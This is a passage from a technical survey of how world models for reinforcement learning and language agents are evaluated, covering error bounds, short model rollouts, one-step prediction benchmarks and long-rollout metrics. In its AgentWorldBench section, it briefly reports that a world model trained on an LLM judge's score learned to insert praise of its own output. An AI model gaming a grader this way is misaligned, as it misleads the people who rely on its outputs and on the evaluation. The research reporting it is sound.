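The lemma uses the largest error in any state, even one the policy never visits. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) proves a version that uses the average error over the states the policy visits in the model. The always-open model has an error of 0.2 at the door and none elsewhere, so its average error over the ten steps of the short route is 0.02. On the route around the door, the average is zero, and the model predicts the return correctly.

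Errors can also cancel, but the lemma adds up reward errors as if they all had the same sign. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) proves that independent, zero-mean reward noise does not bias REINFORCE, a basic method for training policies. Such noise only makes the updates more variable, and averaging over more rollouts reduces that variability. Averaging doesn't remove a systematic reward error, although some systematic errors, such as a constant offset, can leave the choice of actions unchanged.

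### Errors that shrink and errors that grow

Total variation also does not measure how far off a prediction is. If a robot's joint moves to exactly 0.500 radians and the model predicts exactly 0.501, the two distributions do not overlap, so the total variation distance is 1. It would also be 1 if the model predicted that the robot had fallen over. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi, Misra and Littman, 2018) instead uses the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. In the joint example, this distance is 0.001 radians.

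A small miss stays small only if similar states lead to similar outcomes. The Lipschitz constant L measures this. It is the largest factor by which one step can stretch the distance between two states when the agent takes the same action in both. Let e be the distance between the predicted and real states, and let ε be the most that the model gets wrong in one step from a correct input. The next prediction has two sources of error. The model starts from a state that is off by e, which contributes at most Le, and it makes a new error of at most ε. Starting from a correct state, the error after H steps is therefore at most:

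ε(1 + L + L² + … + L^(H−1)) = ε(L^H − 1)/(L − 1)

When L is exactly 1, the sum is εH. With a one-step error of 0.01, the bound is:

| L | After 10 steps | After 50 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1.1 | 0.16 | 11.6 | 1,378 |

When L is below 1, old errors fade and the total error never exceeds ε/(1 − L). For example, a ball rolling into a bowl settles at the bottom even if its starting point changes slightly. When L is above 1, as for a pencil balanced on its tip, errors can grow exponentially. The bound holds with the smaller of the model's L and the real environment's, so one of them can be less smooth. Walls and doors raise L. In the 2018 paper's grid example, L is 2 because a wall can stop one of two neighbouring agents while the other moves on. After ten steps, the bound is 1,023 times the one-step error.

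The same drift adds to the reward head's error. If the reward changes by at most L_r per unit of distance between states, the predicted reward after k steps of a fixed action sequence is off by at most:

ε_r + L_r ε(L^k − 1)/(L − 1)

With ε_r = 0.01, L_r = 1 and the middle row of the table, the bound on the reward error after 50 steps is 0.51. Testing the reward head on recorded states would measure only the 0.01. Even an exact reward formula gives wrong rewards when the predicted states it uses have drifted. Where the walking robot's speed reward is steepest, a drift of 0.1 in the predicted speed changes the reward by about a third. If the reward jumps from 0 to 1 on success, L_r can be arbitrarily large, because a tiny difference in position can decide the outcome. Predicted episode endings are just as sensitive when a tiny difference in position decides whether the episode ends.

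Early errors also matter more because more of the episode follows them. In their work on multi-step models, Asadi and colleagues weight the error at step h of an H-step episode by the H − h steps that remain. In a 50-step episode, an error at the first step has 49 times the weight of an error at the 49th. Their multi-step model removes this weighting, but its predictions further ahead may have larger errors.

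When a policy chooses the actions, a drifted state can also lead it to choose a different action. Timor and colleagues include this effect in a bound on the return:

Δ ≤ ε_r/(1 − γ) + γL_r(1 + L_π)ε / [(1 − γ)(1 − γL_f(1 + L_π))]

Here L_f is the constant for the dynamics, and L_π measures how strongly the policy's action changes with the state. The bound holds only if γL_f(1 + L_π) is below 1. At a discount of 0.99 with dynamics that preserve distances (L_f = 1), L_π must be below about 0.01, so the policy can hardly respond to the state. This is too strict for many tasks, partly because the formula counts every reaction by the policy as widening the gap, even when the reaction narrows it, as when a policy keeps a robot upright. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) instead uses one factor, η, for the policy and the model acting together. If η is 0.9, one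 of the two horizon factors of 100 in the transition term falls to about 9.

Timor and colleagues tested how loose their bound is by calculating the actual gap for 525 combinations of a simple environment, a policy and a deliberately altered model. The bound held in every case. At the median it was about 65 times the actual gap, but in the most extreme cases the gap reached 99.9% of the bound. The environments were deterministic and had known formulas, so the factor of 65 may not apply to a learned model of a game or a website.

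Song and Cai (2026), in *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models*, found a larger mismatch in models of networks whose nodes influence one another. They estimated L from the network's connections and the model's weights. When every node was connected to every other, the estimate was about 225, which would allow an enormous error after 32 steps, but the median squared error was 0.00017, the lowest of the seven types of network they tested. The estimate multiplies together the most that each part of the model could amplify an error, but every part may amplify an actual error by less. Error still tended to grow faster when the estimate was larger.

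Developers can use bounds like these to work out which errors could matter. With γ = 0.99, L_f = 0.75, L_π = 0.2 and L_r = 1, a unit of transition error raises the bound about 11 times as much as a unit of reward error. Timor and colleagues use this ratio to decide how to divide a budget between recording transitions and labelling rewards. Developers can't use the bounds to find the size of the gap in a particular system, because the same bound can hold whether the gap is close to the limit or 65 times smaller. Finding the actual gap requires measurements of the system itself, such as error curves from long rollouts.

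### Short rollouts from real states

The simulation lemma assumes a fixed policy, but training inside the model selects the policy and can lead to model exploitation. Lobel and Parr show that the resulting loss is at most twice the lemma's bound Δ, because the model's estimate can be up to Δ too high for the policy that scores best in the model and up to Δ too low for the policy that is best in the real environment. In the maze, the model's estimate is 0.38 too high for the door policy and correct for the way round, so choosing the door can lose at most 0.38. The actual loss is 0.80 − 0.52 = 0.28.

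Training also causes distribution shift, so the model's error on old recordings may no longer apply. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, add a term for this. Let ε_m be the model's average total variation error on data from the old policy, and let ε_π be the largest total variation distance between the old and new policies' action probabilities in any state. With rewards of at most r_max, the real return is at least the model's return minus:

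2γr_max(ε_m + 2ε_π)/(1 − γ)² + 4r_max ε_π/(1 − γ)

With a discount of 0.99, a maximum reward of 1 and both errors at 0.01, the penalty is 598. The model's error accounts for 198 of this and the change in policy for the other 400. So even a model with no error on the old data would have no useful guarantee after a 1% change in policy.

Janner and colleagues' alternative is the branched rollout. It starts from a state that the old policy reached in the real environment, and then follows the new policy in the model for only k steps. An agent can therefore practise the end of a 1,000-step task without a 1,000-step rollout. The penalty becomes:

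2r_max [γ^(k+1) ε_π/(1 − γ)² + (γ^k + 2)ε_π/(1 − γ) + k(ε_m + 2ε_π)/(1 − γ)]

More model steps reduce the part of the return that depends on the old policy, but they add model error. The first model step reduces the terms inside the brackets by ε_π/(1 − γ) and increases them by (ε_m + 2ε_π)/(1 − γ). The increase is always larger, and later steps bring even smaller reductions. Taken literally, the theorem implies that k = 0 is best, which means not using the model.

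Janner and colleagues attribute this to the assumption that the model gets worse as fast as the policy changes. They trained models on one policy's data and measured the error as the policy moved away from it. The error rose, but more slowly when the model had more training data. They therefore replaced ε_m + 2ε_π with ε_m′, the model's error on the new policy's states. With this change, each extra step removes γ^k ε_π/(1 − γ) from the error bound and adds ε_m′/(1 − γ), so it helps while γ^k ε_π is greater than ε_m′. For example, if the policies differ by 0.05, the model's error is 0.04 and the discount is 0.99, the best length is 23 steps. If the model's error is greater than the policy difference of 0.05, the best length is again zero.

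Their algorithm, MBPO (model-based policy optimization), makes many short rollouts of this kind with an ensemble of networks that predict both the next state and the reward. On the simulated four-legged robot Ant, MBPO performed as well after 300,000 real steps as the same learner without a model did after 3 million. Giving that learner more updates per real step didn't close the gap on the one-legged Hopper, so the model's data contributed to MBPO's advantage.

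Janner and colleagues got their best results on Hopper by lengthening the model rollouts from 1 step to 15 during training, but single-step rollouts kept much of the benefit. They judged the Hopper model accurate enough for 200-step rollouts, yet training on rollouts that long produced worse policies than training on shorter ones. At 500 steps the model was too inaccurate to be useful. They found little sign of model exploitation. On Hopper, returns in the model correlated closely with real returns, and across tasks the model tended to underestimate them.

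These results favour short rollouts for training. A k-step rollout covers only part of the return, so MBPO needs a separately learned estimate of the value after step k. Checking whether a policy completes a 500-step task inside the model, however, still requires the full rollout and a correctly predicted ending.

### A wrong model with the right values

In *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) argue that many differences between predicted and real next states don't matter to an agent that plans by comparing values. The bounds discussed so far treat every such difference as a potential loss. Grimm and colleagues call two models value equivalent if both give the same expected reward plus discounted next value for every policy and value function in chosen sets.

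Suppose an action leads with equal probability to a state worth 0 or a state worth 10. A model that always predicts a third state, worth 5, has a total variation error of 1, the maximum. But it gives the action the correct expected value, so the error doesn't affect a planner that uses only this value. Similarly, a model of a maze could predict the wrong pattern on every wall without affecting the best route.

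Each extra policy or value function that the model must match rules out some wrong models. Only a perfect model matches all possible policies and value functions, but a small set leaves much of the model undetermined. For example, with 10 states and 2 actions, the table of transition probabilities has 180 free numbers. If a model matches three independent value functions for both actions, up to 140 degrees of freedom remain, according to Grimm and colleagues' formula.

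This freedom helps when the model is too small to represent everything. Grimm and colleagues trained models with restricted capacity on data from random actions in two grid tasks and a pole-balancing task. They trained some to give the right values and others by maximum likelihood, which favors accurate prediction of the next state. The models trained on values led to better policies, especially when capacity was most restricted. MuZero applies a similar principle at a larger scale, learning to predict rewards, values and its own choice of moves without reconstructing the screen or board.

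A model fitted to one set of policies can fail on others. *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) tested models from different stages of MuZero's training. Each was most accurate for the policy from the same stage, and early models made large errors on later policies in two control tasks, Cart Pole and Lunar Lander. This is a serious limitation because planning requires identifying policies better than the current one, and it would matter even more for a simulator intended to test policies from other sources.

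Training on values can also distort a model's odds. Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, show that the usual loss, computed from single samples, unintentionally penalises variation in the model's own predictions. In the example with values of 0 and 10, a model with the correct odds has an average squared error of 50, because its sample and the real one often disagree. A model that always predicts 5 has an error of 25, so the loss favours it even though the real value is never 5.

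Voelcker and colleagues correct the model's loss by drawing several samples and subtracting their variance. They found no such easy correction for the way MuZero learns its value function. *λ-models* (2023) had shown that MuZero's method can give wrong values in random environments even when the model is correct. Deterministic models avoid the unwanted penalty and can predict one-step values accurately, though random models performed better in some environments.

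Whether an inaccurate picture is harmless therefore depends on how the model is used. It may not matter to a planner that uses only values, but a policy that acts on pictures can respond to the wrong pattern on the wall. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds that a model with enough information for its task may still omit facts needed for safety. Two histories can lead to the same predicted reward but differ in something that determines which action is safe.

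### Perfect dynamics in place of learned ones

When an agent trained with a model does badly, the model's errors may not be the main cause. Palenicek, Lutter and Peters (2022) tested this in *Revisiting Model-based Value Expansion* by comparing a learned ensemble with perfect dynamics, provided by the physics simulator that served as the real environment. They used value expansion, in which the learner estimates a state's value by rolling the model forward H steps, adding up the rewards, and using a learned value estimate for everything after that. The comparison covered five simulated control tasks, rollouts of 1 to 30 steps, and five random seeds.

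With perfect dynamics, longer rollouts generally helped the agent learn from fewer real steps. Most of the gain came by 5 or 10 steps, and extending rollouts to 20 or 30 added little. On two tasks, performance fell slightly at 30. With the learned model, longer rollouts badly hurt training on Hopper and on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, and the agent failed to solve HalfCheetah at all with 30-step rollouts. Model error was probably the main cause, since perfect dynamics removed most of this damage.

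A 2023 follow-up, *Diminishing Return of Value Expansion Methods in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found that agents needed comparable amounts of real data with perfect and learned dynamics. Value expansion on recorded steps, without a model, did about as well. *Diminishing Return of Value Expansion Methods* (2024) likewise reports no substantial gain in data efficiency from a perfect model.

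These experiments show that a poor result from an agent is weak evidence of a poor model. They used short rollouts and relied on a learned value estimate for the rest of the episode, so accuracy may still matter in a simulator that has to run a whole episode. Where the real environment is itself a program, developers can run the same comparison by giving the agent the real dynamics. If the agent still does badly, a more accurate dynamics model is unlikely to be enough to fix the problem.

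## Tests of single predictions against recorded steps

One-step prediction is the most direct way to compare a model's predicted observations, rewards and termination signals with the recorded ones. Each test starts from the real history, so a mistake at step 5 does not affect the test at step 6. A recording of 1,000 steps provides up to 1,000 tests without running the environment again.

Rewards and termination signals are easy to compare because they are numbers. Text observations are harder to compare because two descriptions of the same situation can share few words, and a one-word difference can lead an agent to take the opposite action.

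### What counts as a match

Exact match accepts a prediction only if it is identical to the record. It suits environments that store their state as a list of properties, but in free text it rejects every harmless rewording. Long responses are also more likely to fail, since a model that gets each token right 99.9% of the time reproduces a 200-token response exactly only 82% of the time. *AGI Maze Prediction Datasets* (2026) reports the same problem with written records of maze episodes, where accurate prediction of individual bytes did not guarantee a perfect record.

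Word overlap gives partial credit, usually as an F1 score over the words of the two texts. Suppose the real observation is "The mug is on the table and the apple is in the fridge". The prediction "There is a mug on the table. The fridge contains an apple" is correct and scores 64%. A prediction that incorrectly swaps the mug and the apple scores 100%, because it uses exactly the same words as the record.

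*MemWM* (2026) uses a similar kitchen example to argue for comparing facts instead of words. It turns both texts into lists of facts, such as "mug on table", and calculates F1 over the facts. The correct rewording now scores 100% and the swap scores 0%. The drawback is that mistakes in extracting the facts affect the score. *MemWM* uses a small language model to extract them in two of its three environments.

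Embedding distance, which RWML uses for its training reward, compares the predicted and recorded texts as vectors. Rewording has little effect on it, but a small change in the text can matter a great deal to the agent. *Beyond State Consistency* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that an embedding-based score, word F1 and a GPT-4o judge all gave higher scores to shopping pages missing the product the agent needed than to pages missing only irrelevant products.

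A language model can also act as the judge, with the real response in front of it. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) introduces AgentWorldBench, a set of 2,170 single predictions from terminals, software projects, web searches and four other kinds of environment. The judge scores each prediction from 1 to 5 on format, factuality, consistency, realism and quality, and the average becomes a score out of 100. The judge's instructions treat different content differently:

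- The output of a calculation or the contents of a file the agent reads must match exactly.
- Details that were there before the episode, such as the installed version of a compiler, need only be plausible.
- Process numbers and timestamps need only have the right format and a sensible range.

Three judges from different companies gave different absolute scores but ranked the models almost identically, with rank correlations of 0.92 to 0.99. But the average score can hide serious errors. Factuality is one of its five parts, so false facts in a well-formatted prediction lower the score by at most 20 points, even though a plausible but wrong compiler version can determine whether the agent's program runs. When the judge's score was used as a training reward, the world model learned to insert praise for its own output, such as a statement that an operation had completed successfully. AgentWorldBench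 scores only observations, so it provides no evidence about rewards or episode endings.

### ByteSized32-State-Prediction

*Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?* (Wang, Todd and colleagues, 2024) reports an influential early test that covered observations, rewards and episode endings. The researchers built its dataset, ByteSized32-State-Prediction, from 31 short text games about science and everyday tasks. They modified each game to output its full state as a list of objects and properties. They then followed a correct solution to each game and recorded every valid action at each step, which gave 76,369 transitions.

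The test used 2,954 transitions, with up to ten that changed the state and ten that didn't for each action verb. The model received the full current state, so it didn't have to infer any hidden facts. It also received a task description, one or two worked examples and, in most versions, the game's rules. A prediction counted as correct only if every property was right.

Wang and colleagues divided each step into three parts. If the agent turns on a tap, the direct effect of the action is that the tap is on. The environment then makes a change of its own, as water fills the cup in the sink. Finally, the game updates its progress, meaning the score, whether the game is over and whether the agent has won. They tested GPT-4 on each part separately and on whole steps. Its best results on the state, across different versions of the rules and output format, were:

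| What GPT-4 predicted | Steps with a change | Steps without a change |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect of the action | 77.1% | 90.2% |
| Environment's own change | 49.7% | 93.8% |
| Whole step | 59.9% | 73.9% |

GPT-4 had the most trouble predicting the environment's own changes. When it predicted a whole step at once, it tended to focus on the action's effects and leave these changes out. It predicted most yes-or-no properties well but often got temperatures and camera settings wrong.

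GPT-4 predicted game progress correctly in 92.1% of cases with rules that a language model had written from the game's code, in 81.8% with rules written by a human expert, and in 61.5% without rules. Without rules, GPT-4 could use common sense to infer that a tap fills a cup, but not how many points the game gives for it. The 92.1% is a favourable figure for a simulator because GPT-4 received the true next state when it predicted progress, whereas in a rollout it would have to use its own predicted state. The figure also combines score and completion, so it doesn't show how often GPT-4 predicted the ending correctly.

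Four members of Wang's team attempted 100 steps from five games on which GPT-4 had done especially badly. They averaged 80% accuracy, against 49% for GPT-4, so even people who knew the task got one step in five wrong. The size of the gap means little, because the team had chosen the steps so that GPT-4 would get about half of them right.

### Does 59.9% per step mean failure after ten?

Wang and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 was not a reliable simulator. In support, they calculated that if each step is right 59.9% of the time, accuracy after ten steps is 0.599¹⁰, or about 0.6%.

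This estimate of how often all ten predictions are right assumes that errors are independent. In practice they probably cluster, because some games are harder than others. Suppose a model is right on 90% of steps in half the games and 30% in the other half. Its average accuracy is 60%, but it would get all ten predictions right about 17% of the time, almost always in the easier games.

The calculation also assumes that a model never recovers from a mistake, although a later action can overwrite one. If the model wrongly predicts that a door is open and the agent then closes it, the predicted state is correct again. If a correct state stays correct with probability 0.599 at each step and a wrong one becomes correct with probability 0.2, the state is correct about a third of the time after ten steps. The real chance of recovery might be much lower, because after a mistake the model has to continue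 from a history unlike any in the recordings.

Some mistakes also don't affect the task. In the text game TextWorld, Li and colleagues' fine-tuned model matched 70.6% of responses exactly. By the same arithmetic, only 3% of ten-step episodes would be perfect, yet the model's average consistency ratio was 0.92, partly because TextWorld can describe the same situation in several ways. So although a long simulation would rarely be perfect, 0.6% is a poor estimate of how often it would be useful.

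### Steps where nothing changes

Many actions have no effect, such as pushing a locked door or giving a command the game doesn't recognise. A model can predict these steps correctly by repeating the current state, so the overall score depends heavily on how many of them the test includes.

About 59% of the test transitions in ByteSized32-State-Prediction changed nothing, so a program that always returned its input would score about 59%. That is slightly better than Wu and colleagues' model did after training with a simple reward for full matches, and not far below GPT-4's overall score. Steps with and without changes need separate scores because the program would get every step with a change wrong.

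In ordinary recordings, the mix of successful and failed actions depends on the agent. One untrained agent in ALFWorld failed to execute 98% of its actions when it had no list of valid ones. A world model could do well on such a recording by predicting failure every time. *Qwen-AgentWorld* removed steps that caused no effective change from its training data for graphical interfaces, because such steps would teach the model to copy the previous screen whatever the agent did.

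### Facts that the history does not contain

Some mistakes don't reflect the quality of the model, because its input lacks the information needed for a correct prediction. If a closed drawer is equally likely to contain any of ten objects and the history contains no clue, no model can predict its contents exactly more than 10% of the time. The input can also lack facts that are already known. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) points out that when the full state is too large for a prompt, a fixed selection of text may leave out the relevant part.

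Evaluators can give the model the full state, as Wang and colleagues did, or instruct a judge to excuse details that can't be predicted from the model's input. Excusing them makes the score fairer but less informative about how well the model simulates the environment. If an agent is looking for a mug, its success depends on what the drawers contain. A model that puts a mug in every drawer and one that puts a mug in every tenth drawer could both pass, because each single prediction is plausible. To tell them apart, an evaluator has to compare how often a mug appears across many predictions from similar situations.

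Another option is to measure the probability that the model gives to the real response. *ECHO* (Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2026) did this for agents that work in a computer terminal. Training one agent to predict terminal output reduced its average loss per token from 0.24 to 0.07 on one set of tasks, which means the typical probability of the correct token rose from about 79% to 93%. Like the training loss, this measure favours accurate probabilities but penalises rewording. It also requires access to the model's probabilities.

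### Later models

Models trained on recordings from the environment they imitate have improved most. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of text world models, calls their lead over models given only instructions and examples one of the field's most consistent findings. In Li and colleagues' tests, for instance, small fine-tuned models matched over 98% of responses in ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, while the best prompted model matched 77% and 73%.

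Scores are lower in more varied environments. When AgentWorldBench appeared in June 2026, a Qwen model trained specifically as a world model had the best overall score, 58.7 out of 100. GPT-5.4 scored 58.3 and Claude Opus 4.8 56.6. The best score was 70.1 for calls to software tools and 68.5 for software engineering, but only 37.8 for web search, where the model has to predict the contents of pages it may never have seen. These scores are averages of a judge's ratings, so they are not comparable with GPT-4's 59.9%, which is the share of steps it predicted exactly right.

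Access to past interactions can improve a model's predictions without further training. In October 2026, *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* reported that gpt-5.6-sol scored 55.8 on the terminal tasks with the prompt alone, and 65.4 when it also had a system for tracking the state and a reference book compiled from 20 recorded episodes.

### Does better prediction make better agents?

Several methods train an agent to predict the next observation in the hope that it will act better. RWML's agents became more successful, but this kind of training also changes how the model reasons and writes, so the improvement might not come from knowing more about the environment.

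Che, Yan and colleagues tested this in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (September 2026) by training copies of a 7-billion-parameter model with different rewards. One copy earned a reward when the embedding similarity between its prediction and the true next observation was above 0.8. Another earned a reward for matching an observation from an unrelated step. A third received rewards by coin flip.

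To measure prediction, they used 1,200 steps that were not in the training data. A separate language model judged whether each prediction had the right effect of the action. It ignored wording and did not require facts that only the action could reveal, such as what was inside a container. It did reject invented events. If the agent only walked to a cupboard, a prediction that the cupboard also opened was wrong. To measure acting, they gave each agent 64 attempts at every task. The results on ALFWorld, with a list of valid actions at each step, were:

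| Training reward | Correct predictions | Success per attempt | Tasks solved at least once in 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.8% | 11.5% | 56.2% |
| True next observation | 57.0% | 37.3% | 83.9% |
| Unrelated observation | 27.3% | 34.6% | 83.2% |
| Coin flip | 52.8% | 30.4% | 87.2% |

The agent trained on unrelated observations became much worse at prediction but succeeded three times as often as the untrained agent. Training on true observations raised success per attempt by 26 points, and training on coin flips alone raised it by 19. All the trained agents repeated themselves less and considered alternative actions more often, which may explain much of the gain.

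The agent trained on true observations had the highest success per attempt when it was given the list of valid actions. Without the list, it succeeded in 9.0% of attempts, compared with 14.5% for the agent trained on unrelated observations and 14.3% for the coin-flip agent. On ScienceWorld, training on true observations raised prediction accuracy from 36.7% to 71.7%, but success per attempt rose only from 0.7% to 1.7%.

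Che and colleagues complicated this explanation with another experiment, in which they shuffled the rewards among different predictions for the same step. With training on true observations, shuffling reduced success from 37.3% to 28.4%, so it mattered that the reward depended on the prediction. With training on unrelated observations, shuffling raised prediction accuracy from 27.3% to 49.6% but reduced success from 34.6% to 31.7%.

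*ECHO* gives a more favourable result for learning from the environment's responses. Shrivastava and colleagues added a loss for predicting terminal output to ordinary reinforcement learning, which raised a 14-billion-parameter agent's success rate on TerminalBench-2.0 from 5.2% to 10.8%. The agent also predicted terminal output better, even on episodes recorded from another model. But ordinary reinforcement learning alone improved task success while barely changing prediction, and the comparison doesn't show how much of the added gain came from training on the correct output rather than from other effects of the extra loss.

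The agents in these experiments learn to predict as part of their own training. The experiments don't test whether a more accurate simulator is better for training a separate agent, whose experience changes when the simulator responds wrongly.

### Whose steps the test contains

A one-step score depends on the policy that made the recording. ByteSized32-State-Prediction contains only steps within one action of a correct solution, so it includes few of the situations a confused agent would reach. The text-based recordings in AgentWorldBench come from two Claude models, and a weaker agent might issue commands those models never try.

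In the maze, the model in which the door is always open would score 100% on recordings of an agent that always goes around the door. Even recordings that include the door would not show what the model predicts after wrongly predicting that the agent gets through.

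## Long rollouts compared with real trajectories

An agent inside a world model never gets the real history that a one-step test supplies, so researchers also measure how far a long rollout drifts from a recording. The usual method is open-loop replay:

1. Choose a recorded trajectory and give the model its first state, or its first few observations.
2. Give the model the recorded actions in order. From here on, it receives only its own predictions.
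3. Measure the difference between the prediction and the recording at each step h.
4. Repeat this for many trajectories and plot the error against h.

For state vectors, the error at step h is usually the mean of (ŝₕ − sₕ)² over all trajectories and state dimensions. *Dreamer-SAC* (2026), a study of autonomous driving, replayed 512 trajectories this way. The errors in the model's compact state and predicted reward both grew as the rollouts got longer. Because the actions are fixed, such a test can't show whether a policy would have corrected the drift or made it worse.

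### Choices that change the curve

An error of 0.3 is large for a joint angle with a range of 3 radians, but small for a velocity with a range of 20 radians per second. Without scaling, each adds 0.09 to the squared error. If the evaluator first divides each error by the variable's range, the angle error adds about 44 times as much as the velocity error. Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022), in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, scaled every number in the state to run from 0 to 1. They also plotted the median and two higher percentiles over 100 trajectories, so a few rollouts with very large errors could not dominate the curve.

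Dividing by the standard deviation instead gives a useful reference point, because a model that always predicts the average state then has a root-mean-square error (RMSE) of about 1. Zymla, Thiele and Pitz (2026), in *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty*, used this to test a publicly released model of the four-legged robot ANYmal D, a successor to Li, Krause and Hutter's network. On their own recordings, the model's error stayed at about 1 for all 32 steps, so its forecasts were no better than always predicting the average state. They checked that a mismatch in data format was not the cause.

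Squared error can be misleading when the environment is random. A perfectly realistic rollout that is unrelated to the recording has an RMSE of about 1.41, while always predicting the average gives a better RMSE of 1. Squared error therefore favours the average over a plausible but different future, as it does in training.

Evaluators can instead draw several rollouts from each start and keep the best match, but this favours models whose predictions vary too much. Suppose a door opens 80% of the time in the real environment. With ten rollouts per start, a model with the correct probability matches the recording at least once in about 98% of cases, while a model in which the door opens half the time matches it in 99.9%. Comparing frequencies avoids this problem, because over 1,000 rollouts the door opens about 800 times in the first model and about 500 times in the second.

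Even a nearly perfect model soon leaves the recorded path if the system is chaotic. In *Neural Motion Simulator*, Hao, Lu and colleagues tested their model, MoSim, on the acrobot, a two-link pendulum with a motor at the middle joint. They measured the Lyapunov exponent, the average exponential rate at which tiny differences grow. In the physics simulator that served as the real environment, it was 1.1738, so a difference of 0.00001 would reach 1 after about ten units of time. The exponent in MoSim was 1.1728, so the model reproduced the system's sensitivity almost exactly. This measure would not detect whether MoSim visits some states too often or too rarely.

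The curve also depends on which policy made the recordings. When MoSim models trained on random actions were tested on new recordings of random actions, their mean squared error over 100 steps was 0.10 for the acrobot and 0.22 for a simulated runner. On recordings of a trained agent, the errors were 1.29 and 3.84. But for a simple reaching arm, the change of policy made almost no difference.

Horizons also need a common unit, because many models predict a block of steps at once. *WorldArena 2.0* (2026) recommends counting how many times the model runs, so a 200-step rollout in blocks of 8 counts as 25 runs. The test should also last as long as rollouts in the intended use, because *LongForcing* (2026) points out that a short test cannot detect failures that begin later.

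### What video scores measure and miss

For video, evaluators usually report some of these scores. *Nano World Models* (Huang, Kaushik and colleagues, 2026) uses the first three for short clips and adds the fourth for longer ones.

| Score | What it compares | Better | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio) | Each pixel with the same pixel in the recorded frame | Higher | Small objects that matter to the task |
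| SSIM (structural similarity) | Brightness, contrast and structure in small patches of the two frames | Higher | Whether a changed patch matters |
| LPIPS (learned perceptual similarity) | Features that a pretrained image network finds in the two frames | Lower | Small errors in position or number |
| FVD (Fréchet video distance) | Statistics of a set of generated clips and a set of real ones | Lower | Whether each clip follows from its actions |

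PSNR can be higher for a prediction that is less useful to an agent. For pixel values from 0 to 1, it is 10 log₁₀(1/MSE), where MSE is the mean squared error over the pixels. Suppose a ball covers 10 by 10 pixels of a 256 by 256 image and differs from the background by 0.5. A prediction that omits the ball but is otherwise perfect has a PSNR of 34 dB. A prediction that puts the ball in the right place but makes every pixel 0.05 too bright has a PSNR of only 26 dB, although it would be much more useful to an agent that has to catch the ball.

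FVD converts each clip into a list of features, fits a Gaussian to each set of clips and measures the distance between the two:

FVD = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Here μ is the mean and Σ the covariance of each set. The formula does not compare each generated clip with its own recording. If half the test clips turn left and half turn right, a model that confuses the two commands can therefore get a perfect score. None of the four scores measures the accuracy of the predicted reward or termination signal.

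Averaging over a whole video can hide a failure near the end. *WALL-SS* (2026) gives robot video models the same starting images and up to 60 seconds of prescribed controls, then calculates FVD separately for each three-second window. It also measures the path of the robot's arm, sudden jumps between generated clips, and whether objects and contacts keep their state. The path measure uses dynamic time warping, which stretches or compresses time to find the best match, so an arm that follows the right path at the wrong speed may receive little penalty.

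### What makes errors compound

Lambert, Pister and Calandra looked for the causes of compounding error in simple systems whose behaviour they could control. The state consisted of three numbers and changed according to

s′ = As + Ba + noise

In one experiment, all the eigenvalues of the matrix A were set to the same value, ρ. A disturbance eventually fades if ρ is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. When ρ was well below 1, the models' error soon levelled off. Accuracy fell quickly as ρ approached 1, and above 1 the error grew too fast to plot. These results agree with the error bounds, in which earlier errors fade or grow depending on how much the system stretches differences between states.

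Other factors mattered less. More noise made predictions less accurate but did not make the error grow faster. Increasing the state from 3 numbers to as many as 81 also had little effect on how fast the error grew, as long as the larger system was about as stable. Changing the network's depth, layer size or amount of training data made little difference in these systems.

Lambert, Pister and Calandra found that no type of model was consistently the most accurate across three simulated robot tasks. Measured by long-term error, a linear model and even one that always predicted zero did well against the others, although a constant prediction is useless for choosing actions. In many simulated tasks the error levelled off, but usually only after the predictions had become useless for control. A flat error curve can therefore mean either that a model is stable or that its predictions are already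 far from the real trajectory.

More recent models show similar differences. *SmallWorlds* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2025) compared four architectures on tasks with fully visible states. Each model received 10 real steps and predicted the next 90. In the plots for three tasks, MoSim's error grew exponentially with the horizon, while the error curves for Dreamer's recurrent model, a transformer and a diffusion model were much flatter. Li, Xia and colleagues suggest that these three models gradually lose information about the start and rely instead on what they have learned about the dynamics in general. On a task with a spinning object, error fell over time, probably because the object came to rest.

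Yet MoSim had the lowest average error over the 90 steps on 6 of the 11 tasks in the main comparison. A model whose error grows faster can still have less error than the others for the whole test if it starts with much less. For one rotating body, MoSim's error was about 0.0000001, against 0.001 for the next best model. MoSim had the highest error on the video game Pong, where the state can change abruptly.

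Training on rollouts of different lengths also changes the curve. Zymla, Thiele and Pitz trained models of ANYmal D on their own predictions, as Li, Krause and Hutter had done. One model trained on 32-step rollouts, and another on 8-step rollouts after a short warm-up. An adaptive version stopped a training rollout when its five prediction heads disagreed too much, so its rollouts lengthened as it improved, up to 32 steps. The average RMSE over three training runs, in standard deviations, was:

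| Training rollouts | Error in 32-step test | Error in 160-step test |
|---|---|---|
| 8 steps | 0.274 | 0.458 |
| 32 steps | 0.314 | 0.429 |
| Adaptive | 0.288 | 0.389 |

The 8-step model was the most accurate in the short test and the least accurate in the long one. Zymla, Thiele and Pitz also drew the predicted robot for one held-out rollout. The 8-step and adaptive models both kept the joint error to at most 0.03 radians, or about 2 degrees, through step 32. The 8-step model's predicted robot had collapsed by step 96, while the adaptive model's error was still about 0.08 radians at step 160. The average difference was smaller than this rollout suggests, with the adaptive model's 160-step error 15% lower than the 8-step model's.

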